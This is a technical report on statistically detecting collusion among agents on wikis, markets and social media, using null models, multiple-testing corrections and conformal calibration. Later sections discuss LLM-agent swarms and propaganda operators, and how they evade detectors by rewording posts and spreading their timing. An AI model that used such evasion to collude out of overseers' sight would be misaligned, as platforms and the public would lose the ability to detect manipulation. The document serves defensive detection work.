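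### What a link means

Two agents can be linked in the validated network without having had any contact. When Saracco and colleagues linked 1,559 films by the viewers who had rated them favourably, one cluster consisted of films from widely varying genres that were all released in 1996, the year before the ratings began. They attribute the cluster to viewers' curiosity about new releases. In Pratelli and colleagues' Twitter data, 566 of about 33,000 accounts that shared web addresses passed the test, but 92 of those 566 had no chain of retweets connecting them to the rest of their group.

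### Agents that divide the work

Colluding agents may also avoid each other, as when bidders divide auctions among themselves. Their overlap is then too small, so the defender has to test the lower tail, meaning the probability of an overlap no larger than the one observed. *Inference of monopartite networks from bipartite systems with different link types* gives an example with 100 items. Sharing two items is an unusually large overlap for two nodes with three and four links (p = 0.0036), but a significantly small one for two nodes with 30 and 40 links.

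On a large wiki, though, most innocent pairs of agents edit no pages in common. Under the Poisson approximation, an overlap of zero has a p-value of e^−μ, where μ is the expected overlap. This falls below 0.05 only if μ exceeds three. With 10,000 equally popular pages, each agent would have to edit about 173 pages to reach that level, or about 400 for a cut-off of one in ten million. The lower tail is therefore useful only for very busy agents or a small set of pages.

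Tian and colleagues look for a more specific pattern in 43,837 purchases from a Tesco convenience store. Shoppers seldom buy two brands of tomatoes together, but they buy both brands with the same other products. The paper classes two products as substitutes if they appear together in significantly few baskets and each appears with the same third product in significantly many. The equivalent on a wiki would be two agents that seldom overlap with each other but both overlap heavily with a third. Two writers who cover separate subjects and are allowed to use the same fact-checker would also produce this pattern, so finding it is a reason to check the agents' instructions before suspecting collusion.

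If the log contains quantities such as bids, the defender can test for opposite actions directly. Tumminello and colleagues classified the daily returns of 500 stocks as up, down or neither, relative to the market. They then tested how often two stocks moved together and how often one was up while the other was down. Opposite moves accounted for 10 per cent of the links in their strictest network. The same test would detect a pair of agents in which one bids high whenever the other bids low.

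### Similar actions and the order of events

The overlap counts only exact matches, so two agents that edit neighbouring pages, or post the same message in different words, have an overlap of zero. The defender can merge similar items into one column, but this makes innocent matches more common. If the defender groups the 10,000 equally popular pages into 1,000 topics of ten pages each, the expected overlap rises from 0.25 to about 2.4, and an overlap of four topics has a p-value of about 0.22.

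The defender could restore some of the timing missing from the table of agents and pages by giving each page a separate column for every hour. In a month of 720 hours, two agents that edit at random times would then have an expected overlap of about 0.00035. But almost every column in use would have a single editor, and because the BiCM lets the number of editors per column vary, it would give an expected overlap of about 0.05, more than a hundred times too high. Agents that answer each other after a couple of hours would also no longer count as overlapping, because their edits would fall in different columns.

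The overlap is the same whichever agent acted first, even with hourly columns. The directed model of Caldarelli and colleagues relies on Twitter's record of whose message an account passed on. A wiki log records only the times of edits, so it doesn't show whether the second agent to edit a page had read the first agent's edit.

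## False alarms when every pair is tested

On the wiki with 10,000 equally popular pages, four shared pages give a p-value of 0.00013. That would be strong evidence if the defender had only one pair to test, but among all 499,500 pairs, about 67 should share that many pages by chance.

At the common cut-off of 1 per cent, half a million innocent pairs can produce about 5,000 false alarms. This wiki would produce about 1,080, because overlaps are whole numbers and a pair must share at least three pages to trigger an alarm. The p-value is 2.6 per cent for two shared pages and 0.2 per cent for three. A ring of ten colluding agents has only 45 pairs, so even if the test caught them all, 96 per cent of the alarms would be false.

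| Pages shared (at least) | p-value | Innocent pairs expected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0022 | 1,080 |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 67 |
| 5 | 0.0000066 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 0.00000027 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.0000000097 | 0.005 |

### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of raising even one false alarm by the number of tests and uses the result as the cut-off for each test. It works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Hemerik (2026) explains in *Multiple Testing* that this is true however the tests depend on each other.

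For a risk of 1 per cent and 499,500 pairs, the cut-off is 0.00000002. To meet it, a pair must share at least seven pages, and the minimum would be the same for a risk of 5 per cent. On the wiki with ten popular pages, the minimum is thirteen. *Core of communities in bipartite networks* (2017) uses the same correction and 1 per cent risk for validated networks.

Such a small cut-off is impractical if the p-values come from sampling the null model, because a defender would need about 50 million draws to reach it. *Beyond node strengths* (2026) calculates its p-values this way. When at least one of its models had no significant pairs after correction, the paper compared all the models at an uncorrected 5 per cent. That threshold could produce 25,000 false alarms on a wiki with half a million pairs.

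### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

A defender who plans to review the flagged pairs anyway may not mind a few innocent ones. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged cases that are innocent. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one its own cut-off: the target rate times its position in the list, divided by the number of tests.
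3. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its cut-off.
4. Flag that case and every case before it.

Suppose five pairs have p-values of 0.004, 0.022, 0.028, 0.2 and 0.7, and the target false discovery rate is 5 per cent. The Benjamini-Hochberg cut-offs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is the largest that falls below its cut-off, so the procedure flags the first three pairs, even though the second p-value is above its own cut-off. Bonferroni at 5 per cent would flag only the first.

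On the wiki, this means finding the smallest overlap at which the number of pairs expected by chance is at most 5 per cent of the number in the log. Suppose that all 45 pairs in the ring share at least six pages. At six pages, about 0.14 more pairs are expected by chance, or 0.3 per cent of 45. At five pages, the log should contain about 48 pairs, and the 3.3 expected by chance are 7 per cent of that, which is over the limit. A pair therefore needs six shared pages to be flagged, one fewer than under Bonferroni.

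The number of shared pages needed to flag a pair depends on how much other collusion there is. A ring of twelve agents, which has 66 pairs, would usually lower that number to five. But if a ring of ten shared only five pages per pair, the procedure would most likely flag nobody.

Saracco and colleagues used this procedure with a target of 1 per cent for their trade and film networks. They recommend Bonferroni when few real links are likely and a single false one would be a problem, as in many searches for collusion.

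A false discovery rate target of 5 per cent limits the average share of innocent pairs across lists, so the share in any one list can be higher. If nobody on the wiki is colluding, every flagged pair is innocent, and the target only limits how often the procedure flags anything. Even when the target is met, there can be up to a one in ten chance that at least half of the flagged pairs are innocent. The rate also describes the list as a whole, and the pairs that barely made the list are more likely to be innocent than the rest.

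### Pairs that share an agent

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds if the tests are independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, proved that it also holds under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, this means that a low p-value for one innocent pair can make low p-values for other pairs more likely but never less likely.

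Pairs that share an agent are not independent. If agent A happens to edit more pages than usual, its overlaps with B and with C both tend to rise. Under the BiCM, any dependence between overlaps is positive like this, because the cells are independent and an extra edit cannot reduce an overlap. So the guarantee holds, provided the defender knows the link probabilities in advance.

Saracco and colleagues go too far in saying that the procedure works whether or not the tests are independent. If the null model keeps every degree exactly, the total number of shared pages is fixed, so one pair can share more only if others share less. Fitting the BiCM to the log being tested has a similar effect. The proof also doesn't cover testing for overlaps that are too small as well as too large.

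The practical effect of this is less clear. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, proves that even for normally distributed test statistics, the worst-case false discovery rate can be any multiple of the target if the target is small enough. But the multiple grows very slowly as the target shrinks. With a target of 1 per cent, a counterexample that Dobriban built to exceed the target is proven only to raise the rate to at least 1.04 per cent.

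Correlation between tests is a bigger problem for the result from a single log than for the average over many logs. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, finds that with typical correlations of 0.1, the average share of false discoveries moves by only about 1 per cent of the target, but its standard deviation is about 60 per cent of the target, which would be about three percentage points for a 5 per cent target. The average is stable because noise that produces more false discoveries usually produces more discoveries overall. Sun's calculation assumes that the procedure flags a sizeable share of all the tests, so it may not apply to a search for a few colluding pairs among half a million.

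Benjamini and Yekutieli also offer a version that is valid under any dependence. It divides the target by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For 499,500 pairs the sum is about 13.7, so a target of 5 per cent becomes 0.36 per cent. In the ring of ten, a pair still needs six shared pages. Smaller rings are harder to detect, because the stricter version accepts six shared pages only when at least 38 pairs have that many, while Benjamini–Hochberg requires only three.

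Nguyen and Fithian (2025), in *Controlling the false discovery rate under a non-parametric graphical dependence model*, offer a compromise when the analyst knows which tests are independent of each other. Their method runs Benjamini–Hochberg separately on every set of mutually independent tests, treating all other p-values as 1, and flags every test that any run flags. On the wiki, a set of independent tests is a set of pairs in which no agent appears twice. A ring of ten agents contains five such pairs, and three are enough for six shared pages to count. The method usually takes seconds, even with a million tests.

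| Procedure | Shared pages a pair needs (ring of ten) | Smallest ring flagged if every pair shares exactly six pages |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, 1% | 7 | None |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 5% | 6 | 3 agents |
| Nguyen and Fithian, 5% | 6 | 6 agents |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, 5% | 6 | 10 agents |

All of these corrections require valid p-values. Van Ee, Kanno and colleagues (2026), in *Network knockoffs*, simulated data on pairs of nodes in a network and looked for the features that explain differences between the nodes. Both Benjamini–Hochberg and Benjamini–Yekutieli exceeded their target false discovery rates. Benjamini–Yekutieli controls that rate under any dependence between valid p-values, so the p-values must have been too small.

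On the wiki with ten popular pages, p-values from the hypergeometric test are also too small. A Bonferroni correction at 1 per cent then flags any pair that shares at least seven pages, and about 4,500 innocent pairs will share that many. Getting the null model right therefore matters far more to a defender than choosing between the corrections.

### How rare collusion is

What a defender usually wants to know about an alarm is the probability that it is true. That depends on the base rate, meaning the share of all cases that are guilty. Bayes's rule gives

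share of alarms that are true = (base rate × power) / (base rate × power + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate).

Suppose one group in 1,000 is colluding and a test has 90 per cent power and a 1 per cent false-positive rate. Among 100,000 groups, 100 are colluding and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 innocent groups. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8 per cent, are true.

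Raising the test's power to 100 per cent would increase the share of alarms that are correct to only 9 per cent. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent instead would raise that share to 47 per cent, and cutting it to 0.01 per cent would raise the share to 90 per cent. A detector's AUROC (the probability that it scores a random guilty case above a random innocent one) is therefore a poor guide to whether its alarms are usable. That depends on the detector's power at a very low false-positive rate.

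The defender rarely knows the base rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure partly avoids this problem by comparing the number of pairs that pass the threshold with the number expected to pass by chance. But it needs accurate p-values, and many detectors have no null model from which to calculate them.

### Setting the threshold from innocent cases

A detector might combine overlap, timing and message wording into one score, and nobody can write down that score's distribution among innocent agents. Conformal calibration instead sets a threshold from the scores of cases known to be innocent. With *n* such cases and a false-positive rate of α, the threshold is the *r*-th smallest score, where *r* is (1 − α)(*n* + 1) rounded up. The defender flags any new case that scores higher.

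The reasoning does not depend on the shape of the distribution. If a new innocent case is of the same kind as the *n* calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *n* + 1 scores. With 999 calibration cases, it will have the highest score one time in 1,000. So a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999 innocent calibration cases, and 1 per cent requires at least 99. If the cases are pairs of agents, 999 pairs with no agent in common require 1,998 innocent agents.

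With the minimum of 999 cases, the threshold is the highest innocent score, which varies a lot from one calibration set to the next. The 0.1 per cent false alarm rate is an average over calibration sets, and in about one set in seven the real rate will be more than double that. With 9,999 cases, this happens in about one set in 200. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) similarly found in simulations that the standard method controlled the false discovery rate for a given calibration set only if the set was very large. The paper offers adjusted p-values that are valid for at least 90 per cent of calibration sets.

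Calibration can also produce p-values, from the share of innocent cases that score at least as high as the new one. These p-values depend on each other because they all come from one calibration set, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that existing procedures for controlling the false discovery rate still work with them. With *n* calibration cases, no p-value can be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), so a Bonferroni correction at 1 per cent over all 499,500 pairs would require about 50 million calibration cases.

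The guaranteed false-alarm rate does not hold when new cases differ from the calibration set. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) moved a detector of collusion among AI agents between a committee-voting task and a code-review task, and a threshold set for 1 per cent false alarms produced 2.5 and 4.0 per cent. If one group in 1,000 colludes and the test has 90 per cent power, a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent means that only about 2 per cent of alarms are correct. Recalibrating on honest cases from the new task fixes this and requires no examples of collusion.

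Finding honest cases to calibrate the test may be the hardest part. An operator can be sure that agents did not collude if it ran them in isolation, but isolated agents may behave differently from agents on a busy public wiki. Cases from the live wiki are more representative, but some may involve collusion. With 999 calibration cases, a single colluding group can set the threshold and hide every group that scores lower. Ghanem, whose proposed detector uses conformal calibration for false-alarm rates of 1 and 0.1 per cent, assumes that colluders cannot control the calibration cases.

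### From an alarm to an accusation

A false alarm does little harm if a reviewer examines and dismisses it, but if the platform suspends the agents, their operator may lose bids, customers or its reputation over something the agents did not do. When 8 per cent of alarms are true, suspending every flagged group makes sense only if letting a colluding group continue does more than eleven times as much harm as suspending an innocent one.

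False alarms also tend to fall on the same operators. If the null model underestimates how active an agent is, that agent will seem to overlap too much with many others, and a long list of flagged pairs may result from that one mistake. An agent can also create an overlap on purpose by following a competitor's agent from page to page. Some detectors react to something other than collusion. A detector that Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt from a published design flagged 85 per cent of the agents that had been told to collude and had refused. Acting on those alarms would punish operators whose agents had behaved well.

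It therefore seems sensible to screen first and accuse only after an investigation. A quick test covers every pair or group, and its alarms lead only to harmless steps, such as keeping the logs for longer. An investigation then examines those it flags. In the example with 100,000 groups, the screen flags 1,089. If the investigation also has 90 per cent power and a 1 per cent false-positive rate, and its errors are independent of the screen's, it confirms 81 colluding groups and about ten innocent ones. This makes 89 per cent of the accusations correct, although the two stages together miss 19 of the 100 colluding groups, rather than the ten missed by the screen alone.

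Testing in two stages also reduces the penalty for testing so many pairs. Suppose the defender screens one month of the wiki's log and keeps every pair with at least three shared pages, which leaves about 1,125 pairs, including the ring's 45. The defender then has to test only those pairs in the next month's log, and a Bonferroni correction at 1 per cent requires five shared pages instead of seven. The second test is valid only on new data, because testing the 1,125 pairs on the log used to select them would bring back the original problem of false alarms.

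New data from the same source will not remove every false alarm, because two agents that meet on the same pages while doing the same task will do so again next month. If half of the innocent groups that fail the screen also fail the investigation for such a reason, only 14 per cent of the accusations are correct. Investigators need different evidence, such as the agents' instructions, their messages, or the operator's own explanation.

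## What the tests found among traders, banks and bots

Researchers have run these tests on investors, banks and social media accounts, but almost never on a population in which anyone knew who was colluding. The results therefore show how much similarity the null model didn't explain. They can't show what proportion of colluders a test detects, or how many of the cases it flags are innocent.

### Investors who trade on the same days

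Finland's central register of shareholdings records who buys and sells shares in Finnish companies each day. *Identification of clusters of investors from their real trading activity* (Tumminello, Lillo and colleagues, 2011) used it to study 1,300 days of trading in Nokia, from October 1998 to December 2003. The researchers kept the 11,385 investors who traded on at least 20 days. Days took the place of the wiki's pages, and for each day the researchers recorded whether an investor mainly bought, mainly sold, or did both in nearly equal amounts. These three states give nine possible combinations for each pair of investors, so the 64.8 million pairs required 583 million tests.

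The hypergeometric test, with a Bonferroni correction at 1 per cent, had a p-value cut-off of about 2 in 100 billion. Even so, it found 36,664 links, and 3,118 of the 11,385 investors had at least one. More than half of the links joined investors who matched in both buying and selling, and only 12 joined investors who took opposite sides. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure produced 330,404 links, and 92 per cent of the investors had at least one.

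Nearly every active Nokia investor was linked to another, so a link alone is not grounds for suspicion. Tumminello and colleagues suggest that linked investors may have used similar strategies, followed the same analysts or exchanged information, but their data are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Shared causes seem likely for some clusters, because government bodies and non-profit institutions were over-represented together in several of them, and households were over-represented in the largest, which had 527 members.

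The hypergeometric test treats all days as equally busy. The researchers accepted this because the number of investors buying or selling varied less than tenfold from day to day. But important company news can lead many investors to trade on the same day without coordinating, just as a popular wiki page attracts many unconnected editors. If the standard deviation of the daily number of buyers were half the mean, investors acting independently would share about 25 per cent more buying days than the model predicts.

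Jaeger, Yeung and Lambiotte (2025), in *Needles in a haystack*, added a second null model to account for company news. They studied trades that 70,941 insiders (directors, executives and major shareholders) of US companies had reported to the regulator between 2014 and 2024. They scored each pair of insiders at the same company from 0 to 1 on how closely their trading dates matched, with partial credit for trades less than a week apart. They linked a pair if the score exceeded 0.8, both insiders had made at least eight trades, and their trades had coincided in at least four different weeks.

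They then applied the same rule to 1,000 artificial datasets from each null model. In the random-date model, insiders make as many trades as they really did, but on random days within the periods when companies typically let them trade. In the name shuffle, every trade keeps its date and names move only among trades at the same company in the same short period, so bursts of trading after company news remain.

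| | Real data | Random dates (average) | Shuffled names (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders with a link | 4,650 | 22 | 780 |
| Links | 7,007 | 19 | 1,450 |
| Largest connected group | 40 | 4 | 41 |

Chance explains almost none of the links when the comparison uses random dates, but about a fifth when the shuffle preserves bursts of trading. The rest may still have innocent causes. For example, two executives who both sell on the first Monday of every month would match in the real data but usually not after the shuffle.

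The shuffle also fails for the largest group, about forty insiders, 36 of them from one family. They trade together so consistently that exchanging their names leaves the group intact in every shuffled dataset. Jaeger and colleagues infer that all of its members coordinate, which is plausible, but the shuffle can't provide evidence for it because the baseline contains the same group. The same problem arises when a coalition includes every agent on a wiki. The family may also have had an ordinary reason to trade together, such as a shared adviser.

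Jaeger and colleagues compare their highest-ranked insiders with legal records. Three of the 100 most central insiders sat on the board of a drug company that faced fraud litigation, but the regulator charged other people at the company. The researchers say the top insider in another ranking was prosecuted for insider trading, but the case they cite is a civil class action. Such matches are hard to interpret without knowing how many would turn up among 100 insiders picked at random. Jaeger and colleagues present the method as a way to choose whom to investigate, and say it cannot reliably separate illegal trading from lawful joint responses to public information.

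### Similar portfolios and loans before the 2008 crisis

Similar behaviour can be dangerous even if nobody colludes. When one fund has to sell its shares quickly, prices fall, and other funds with the same holdings lose money and may have to sell too. *Statistically validated network of portfolio overlaps and systemic risk* (Gualdi, Cimini and colleagues, 2016) used the BiCM to look for this risk, with financial institutions as the agents and securities as the pages. The data came from quarterly US filings between 1999 and 2013 and covered roughly 1,500 to 3,500 institutions and 12,500 securities at a time.

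Because the BiCM allows for portfolio size, two pairs of institutions that each had 50 securities in common got different results, and only the pair with the smaller portfolios passed the test. At the end of 2006, the validated network had 1,293 institutions and 93,602 links, an average of 145 links per institution. This average had been growing since 2004 and peaked a few months before share prices began to fall. It dropped sharply in 2008, and by the end of 2013 it was back at 2007 levels.

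The links gave some information about losses. In the worst market falls, linked pairs were almost eight times as likely as overlapping pairs in general to have both institutions among the 300 with the largest losses. But Gualdi and colleagues measured those losses in dollars, which makes large institutions more likely to rank among the 300. When they used percentage returns instead, they got no meaningful result, which they attribute to extreme returns on small portfolios. Because their data contain only one large crisis, they also do not claim that dense networks generally precede crises.

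They set the Bonferroni cut-off by counting only pairs with at least one security in common, which would be risky on a wiki. On the wiki with 10,000 equally popular pages, 78 per cent of innocent pairs have no page in common, so this shortcut would make the cut-off about 4.5 times too lenient.

Testing changes in holdings is more useful than testing the holdings themselves. Gualdi and colleagues built separate networks from what hedge funds had bought and sold in each quarter. The buying network was unusually dense at the end of September 2007, just after many funds with computer-driven strategies had suffered sudden losses. On a wiki, this would mean testing only the pages that agents started editing this month. The time step still has to suit the behaviour. The forced sales probably don't show up in the quarterly filings because they took place within a few days.

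The choice of null model can also affect when a change seems to occur. Squartini, van Lelyveld and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Early-warning signals of topological collapse in interbank networks*, analysed lending among roughly 100 Dutch banks at the end of each quarter from 1998 to 2008. Every node in this network is a bank, and each link points from a borrower to a lender. The researchers counted the pairs of banks that lent to each other and compared this count with two maximum-entropy ensembles. One kept only the total number of links at its observed average, while the other kept each bank's numbers of lenders and borrowers.

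Compared with the ensemble that kept only the total number of links, mutual lending was unusually common until 2008, when it abruptly fell to about the level expected by chance. Compared with the ensemble that kept every bank's degrees, it stayed close to the expected level until the end of 2004, then gradually fell below it over the next three years. The numbers of banks and links showed no unusual change. A supervisor who knew only how many partners each bank had would also have missed the shift, because what changed was who lent to whom.

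The researchers found this signal, which the paper calls a three-year early warning, by looking back at one crisis in one country. They examined 13 patterns of lending among three banks and concentrated on those that stood out. In a fair test, researchers would choose the pattern and the cut-off first, then apply them to another country or crisis. Squartini and colleagues say their results cannot explain why the banks behaved this way. Their two suggested explanations do not involve collusion: banks may have needed fewer offsetting contracts in calm times and become more willing to deal with new partners.

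### Bots in political debates

The social media studies come closer to a defender's problem, because some of the accounts are automated and may be under common control. Caldarelli and colleagues collected 1,082,029 tweets about migration to Italy that 127,275 accounts posted over a month in early 2019. A separate classifier labelled 9,396 of these accounts as bots. The researchers then used their directed null model to find accounts that retweeted a particular author unusually often.

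The validated network had 14,883 accounts and 34,302 links. Only about 2.5 per cent of its accounts were bots, compared with about 7 per cent of all accounts, so most bots' retweets were compatible with chance. A group of 22 human accounts had 22 bots in common among their retweeters, and the group included nine of the ten most influential accounts in the debate. Caldarelli and colleagues call such bots "squads" and say nobody had reported bots shared in this way before.

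The evidence that these bots formed a squad is weaker than it looks. The null model tested each link between an author and a retweeter, not the number of bots that two authors shared. The paper reports that two right-wing party leaders had about 80 and 42 bots among their validated retweeters. Random draws from the roughly 370 bots in the network would give them about nine in common. The expected overlap would be higher if bots preferred one political camp, as people do. A second test, with the authors as agents and the bots as pages, could show whether the 22 bots they shared are more than expected.

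The bot labels are also uncertain. The classifier was right about more than 95 per cent of its training examples, but bots are rare. If it mislabelled 5 per cent of people and 5 per cent of bots, about 6,200 of the 9,396 supposed bots would be people. A supporter who retweets both party leaders every day would then look like a member of a squad.

Bruno and colleagues studied tweets that mentioned Brexit around the British election of December 2019. They labelled accounts with Botometer, a tool that scores how automated an account appears, and chose the cut-off so that 7 per cent of accounts would count as bots. The overall share of bots therefore reflects their choice of cut-off. Bots rose from about 2 per cent of each day's accounts to 11 per cent on election day, mostly within a week, and then quickly declined. This timing is more informative because other cut-offs gave the same pattern,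 although the data can't show whether the bots were new or were existing accounts that had started tweeting about Brexit.

To look for coordination, the researchers used the BiCM to test which bots had retweeted the same hashtags, with a false discovery rate of 5 per cent. Going by the paper's percentages, about 1,700 of the roughly 50,000 bots in the eight main political communities had a validated link. The share was 12 per cent in a community of Donald Trump's supporters and 0.7 per cent in the Labour community. When the researchers used web addresses instead of hashtags, they found no validated links between bots.

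Bruno and colleagues interpret a higher share as more coordination. But supporters of one politician tend to use the same hashtags, and these networks included only bots and accounts that Twitter had suspended. Without ordinary Trump supporters for comparison, 12 per cent is hard to interpret. The low shares elsewhere don't show that the bots acted independently either. Many retweeted only once or a few times, and an account that has used a single hashtag can't share more than one with anybody, so the test had almost no power to detect such accounts.

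Some studies don't use the ensemble to find coordinated accounts. In *Swinging in the States*, Pratelli, Saracco and colleagues (2023) used the BiCM to sort accounts debating the 2020 US election into political communities, and used Botometer to identify bots.

### Detectors with a fixed threshold

Many detectors for social media give each pair of accounts a similarity score and link the pairs that score above a chosen threshold, without using a null model. The framework of Pacheco and colleagues broadly works this way.

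Gualdi and colleagues object that a single threshold is arbitrary and favours institutions with many holdings, just as it favours busy accounts. But the right null model is often unclear, especially for scores that compare the meaning of two posts. An analyst can then use conformal calibration instead.

Both approaches assume that accounts working together resemble each other in some measurable way. Accounts run by language models may resemble each other less, because a model can write a new version of a message for every account at almost no cost.

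### Accounts run by language models

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes swarms of AI agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a common aim and vary what they write. Existing detectors mostly look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, so swarms could evade them by varying their wording and posting at irregular times. The article still recommends that platforms continuously monitor for statistically unusual coordination and that researchers test detectors against simulated swarms, though it doesn't report such a test itself.

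For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers, and added campaigns that a language model had written. Each campaign consisted of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. Each invented channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, along with one or four posts that pushed a made-up story. Unlike in the studies of real bots, the researchers knew exactly which channels belonged to each campaign.

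Some detectors looked for identical texts or links within an hour. Another looked for channels that posted in the same two-minute intervals more often than their activity would predict. All of them failed once the campaign reworded its posts, spread them over several hours or left out the links. The timing detector failed even though it allowed for activity, because a null model doesn't help when the agents no longer share the behavior the test counts. A detector that compared the meaning of posts, even across languages, still found loud campaigns but missed quiet ones. It also raised more false alarms for some political perspectives than for others.

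Rewording defeats some tests but not all, because a campaign can easily change its words and timing but still has to promote something. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network of 50 AI agents. Ten were operators assigned to promote a candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 were ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. The operators knew only the goal in one version, also knew their teammates in another, and held regular strategy sessions in a third. They ran each version three times.

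The researchers measured how much two agents re-shared the same posts, on a scale from 0 to 1, giving less weight to popular posts. They also compared the meaning of the posts the agents wrote themselves.

| | Goal only | Teammates known | Strategy sessions | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-shares by operators that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity of re-shared posts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
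| Similarity of the agents' own posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |

Orlando and colleagues emphasise that operators who knew their teammates coordinated almost as much as those who held strategy sessions. For a defender, the results for operators who had only a common goal may matter more. These operators did not know who their teammates were, but the posts they re-shared were much more alike than those re-shared by ordinary agents. The difference was about 70 per cent of the gap between ordinary agents and operators with strategy sessions. The operators could see each other's posts, so some of this may be imitation, but much of it could come from identical instructions. A detector that flags agents for similar re-shares might therefore flag any group with the same task.

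The comparison probably exaggerates how easy the operators would be to detect. The ordinary agents belonged to two opposed camps, which lowers their average similarity. Ordinary agents sympathetic to the operators would have made a fairer baseline. The differences between the versions are statistically significant in a test that treats every pair of agents as a separate observation, but the pairs are not independent, since ten operators form only 45 pairs per run and each operator belongs to nine of them. The study reports average similarities but does not report how many operators a detector would catch at a given false-positive rate.

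*USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), an article from the researchers' university, reports that a later simulation with 500 agents gave consistent results. The researchers argue in the article that platforms can still detect such campaigns by looking at how accounts behave together instead of the content of each post. This is compatible with the Telegram results, since the detectors that failed there did not measure which posts the channels promoted. Caldarelli and colleagues likewise thought that bots could not avoid retweeting the people they were meant to promote.

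### Why AI agents need their own baseline

Results from human accounts may not carry over to a platform where most of the innocent accounts are also AI agents. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also simulated such a platform, using one language model, Qwen2.5-72B, to simulate 100 Telegram channels, each with the interests and posting habits of a real one. When they added campaigns, every detector failed, even the one that compared the posts' meaning. The innocent channels' posts were about 40 times more alike than those of real channels, so the campaigns no longer stood out.

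The paper treats this uniformity as a flaw in the simulation, since real Telegram channels are more varied. But the simulation might be fairly accurate for someone defending a wiki full of agents that run on the same model. A mixture of models would presumably write more varied text, and so may models newer than Qwen2.5, which dates from 2024.

The simulated channels also made similar choices. Of the messages forwarded by at least one simulated channel, 3.2 per cent were forwarded by four or more, compared with 1.1 per cent for the real channels and 0.1 per cent in a simpler simulation where each channel chose messages independently according to its past habits. Nobody had told the language model's channels to work together, but they saw many of the same messages and tended to pick the same ones. A defender who used the independent simulation as a null model would mistake such similar choices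 for coordination.

The BiCM would correct for part of this effect, because it controls for each message's popularity. It would not correct for a shared model leading two agents to choose the same obscure messages repeatedly. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of AI agents' logs against a maximum-entropy ensemble, so the size of the remaining effect is unknown.

The simulation by Orlando and colleagues would be a good place to start. Its records of which agent re-shared which post already form a bipartite network. The 50 agents make only 1,225 pairs, so a Bonferroni correction at 1 per cent would set the cut-off at about 0.000008. Since the researchers know which agents are operators, they could measure the test's power and its false alarms. They could also compare operators who know only the goal with operators who plan together. If the test linked operators equally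 often in both groups, it would be detecting their common instructions rather than their planning.

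## Testing whether agents act in step, and the 2026 wiki case

Most logs record the time of each action, but overlap tests make little use of it. Two agents that answer each other's posts should edit the same page close together in time. A time-window test finds every pair of edits made to the same page within a set period, such as ten minutes, and counts the pairs that come from two different agents.

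Analysts rarely have a formula for how large that count should be by chance, because agents work in bursts and some pages are busier than others. They therefore use a permutation test, which compares the real log with copies in which they have shuffled some of the labels. If *b* of *B* shuffled copies have a count at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1), where the added 1s include the real log as one of the possible arrangements. The p-value is valid only if every arrangement was equally likely under the null hypothesis, so changing which labels are shuffled also changes the hypothesis being tested.

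### Shuffling names, times or whole sequences

Suppose a page receives six edits in a day, from agent A at 9:00, 13:00 and 17:00, and from agent B at 9:05, 13:04 and 17:06. Three pairs of edits fall within a ten-minute window, each with one edit from A and one from B.

The defender could randomly reassign the agents' names among the six edits. There are 20 ways to give each agent three edits, and eight of them put both agents in every pair, so the p-value is 0.4. This shuffle leaves the edit times unchanged, so the edits still come in pairs under every reassignment. The null hypothesis is that, given those times, chance determined which agent made each edit.

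The defender could instead keep the gaps between B's edits and shift B's whole sequence around the clock by a random number of minutes. Only 19 of the 1,440 possible shifts leave all three of B's edits within ten minutes of A's, so the p-value is 0.013. The null hypothesis is now that each agent has its own rhythm, unrelated to the other's. The log is fairly good evidence against this hypothesis, though it gave no evidence against the first one. A scheduler that starts both agents at nine, one and five would also produce this result, even without collusion.

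Shuffling the edit times across the whole log, without changing each edit's agent name or page, preserves the wiki's busy hours but breaks up every agent's working sessions. Agents that work in sessions will then look unusual compared with the shuffled logs, even if each works alone.

Shifting whole sequences keeps each agent's sessions intact but can move agents to times when they could not have acted. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reports that the median time between a name's first and last edit on the German wiki was two hours. Shifting such a name's edits by several days would often move them to a time when its task was not running. Small shifts avoid this. A defender can also restrict a name shuffle to short periods, as in the study of company insiders.

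Tables of pairs need another kind of shuffle. Suppose one table records which of six agents edited a page within an hour of each other, and another records which of them mention each other by name. In both, the linked pairs are 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, so each agent has exactly one partner. The defender would ignore this constraint by placing three links at random among the 15 possible pairs, which gives a probability of 1/455 that all three match.

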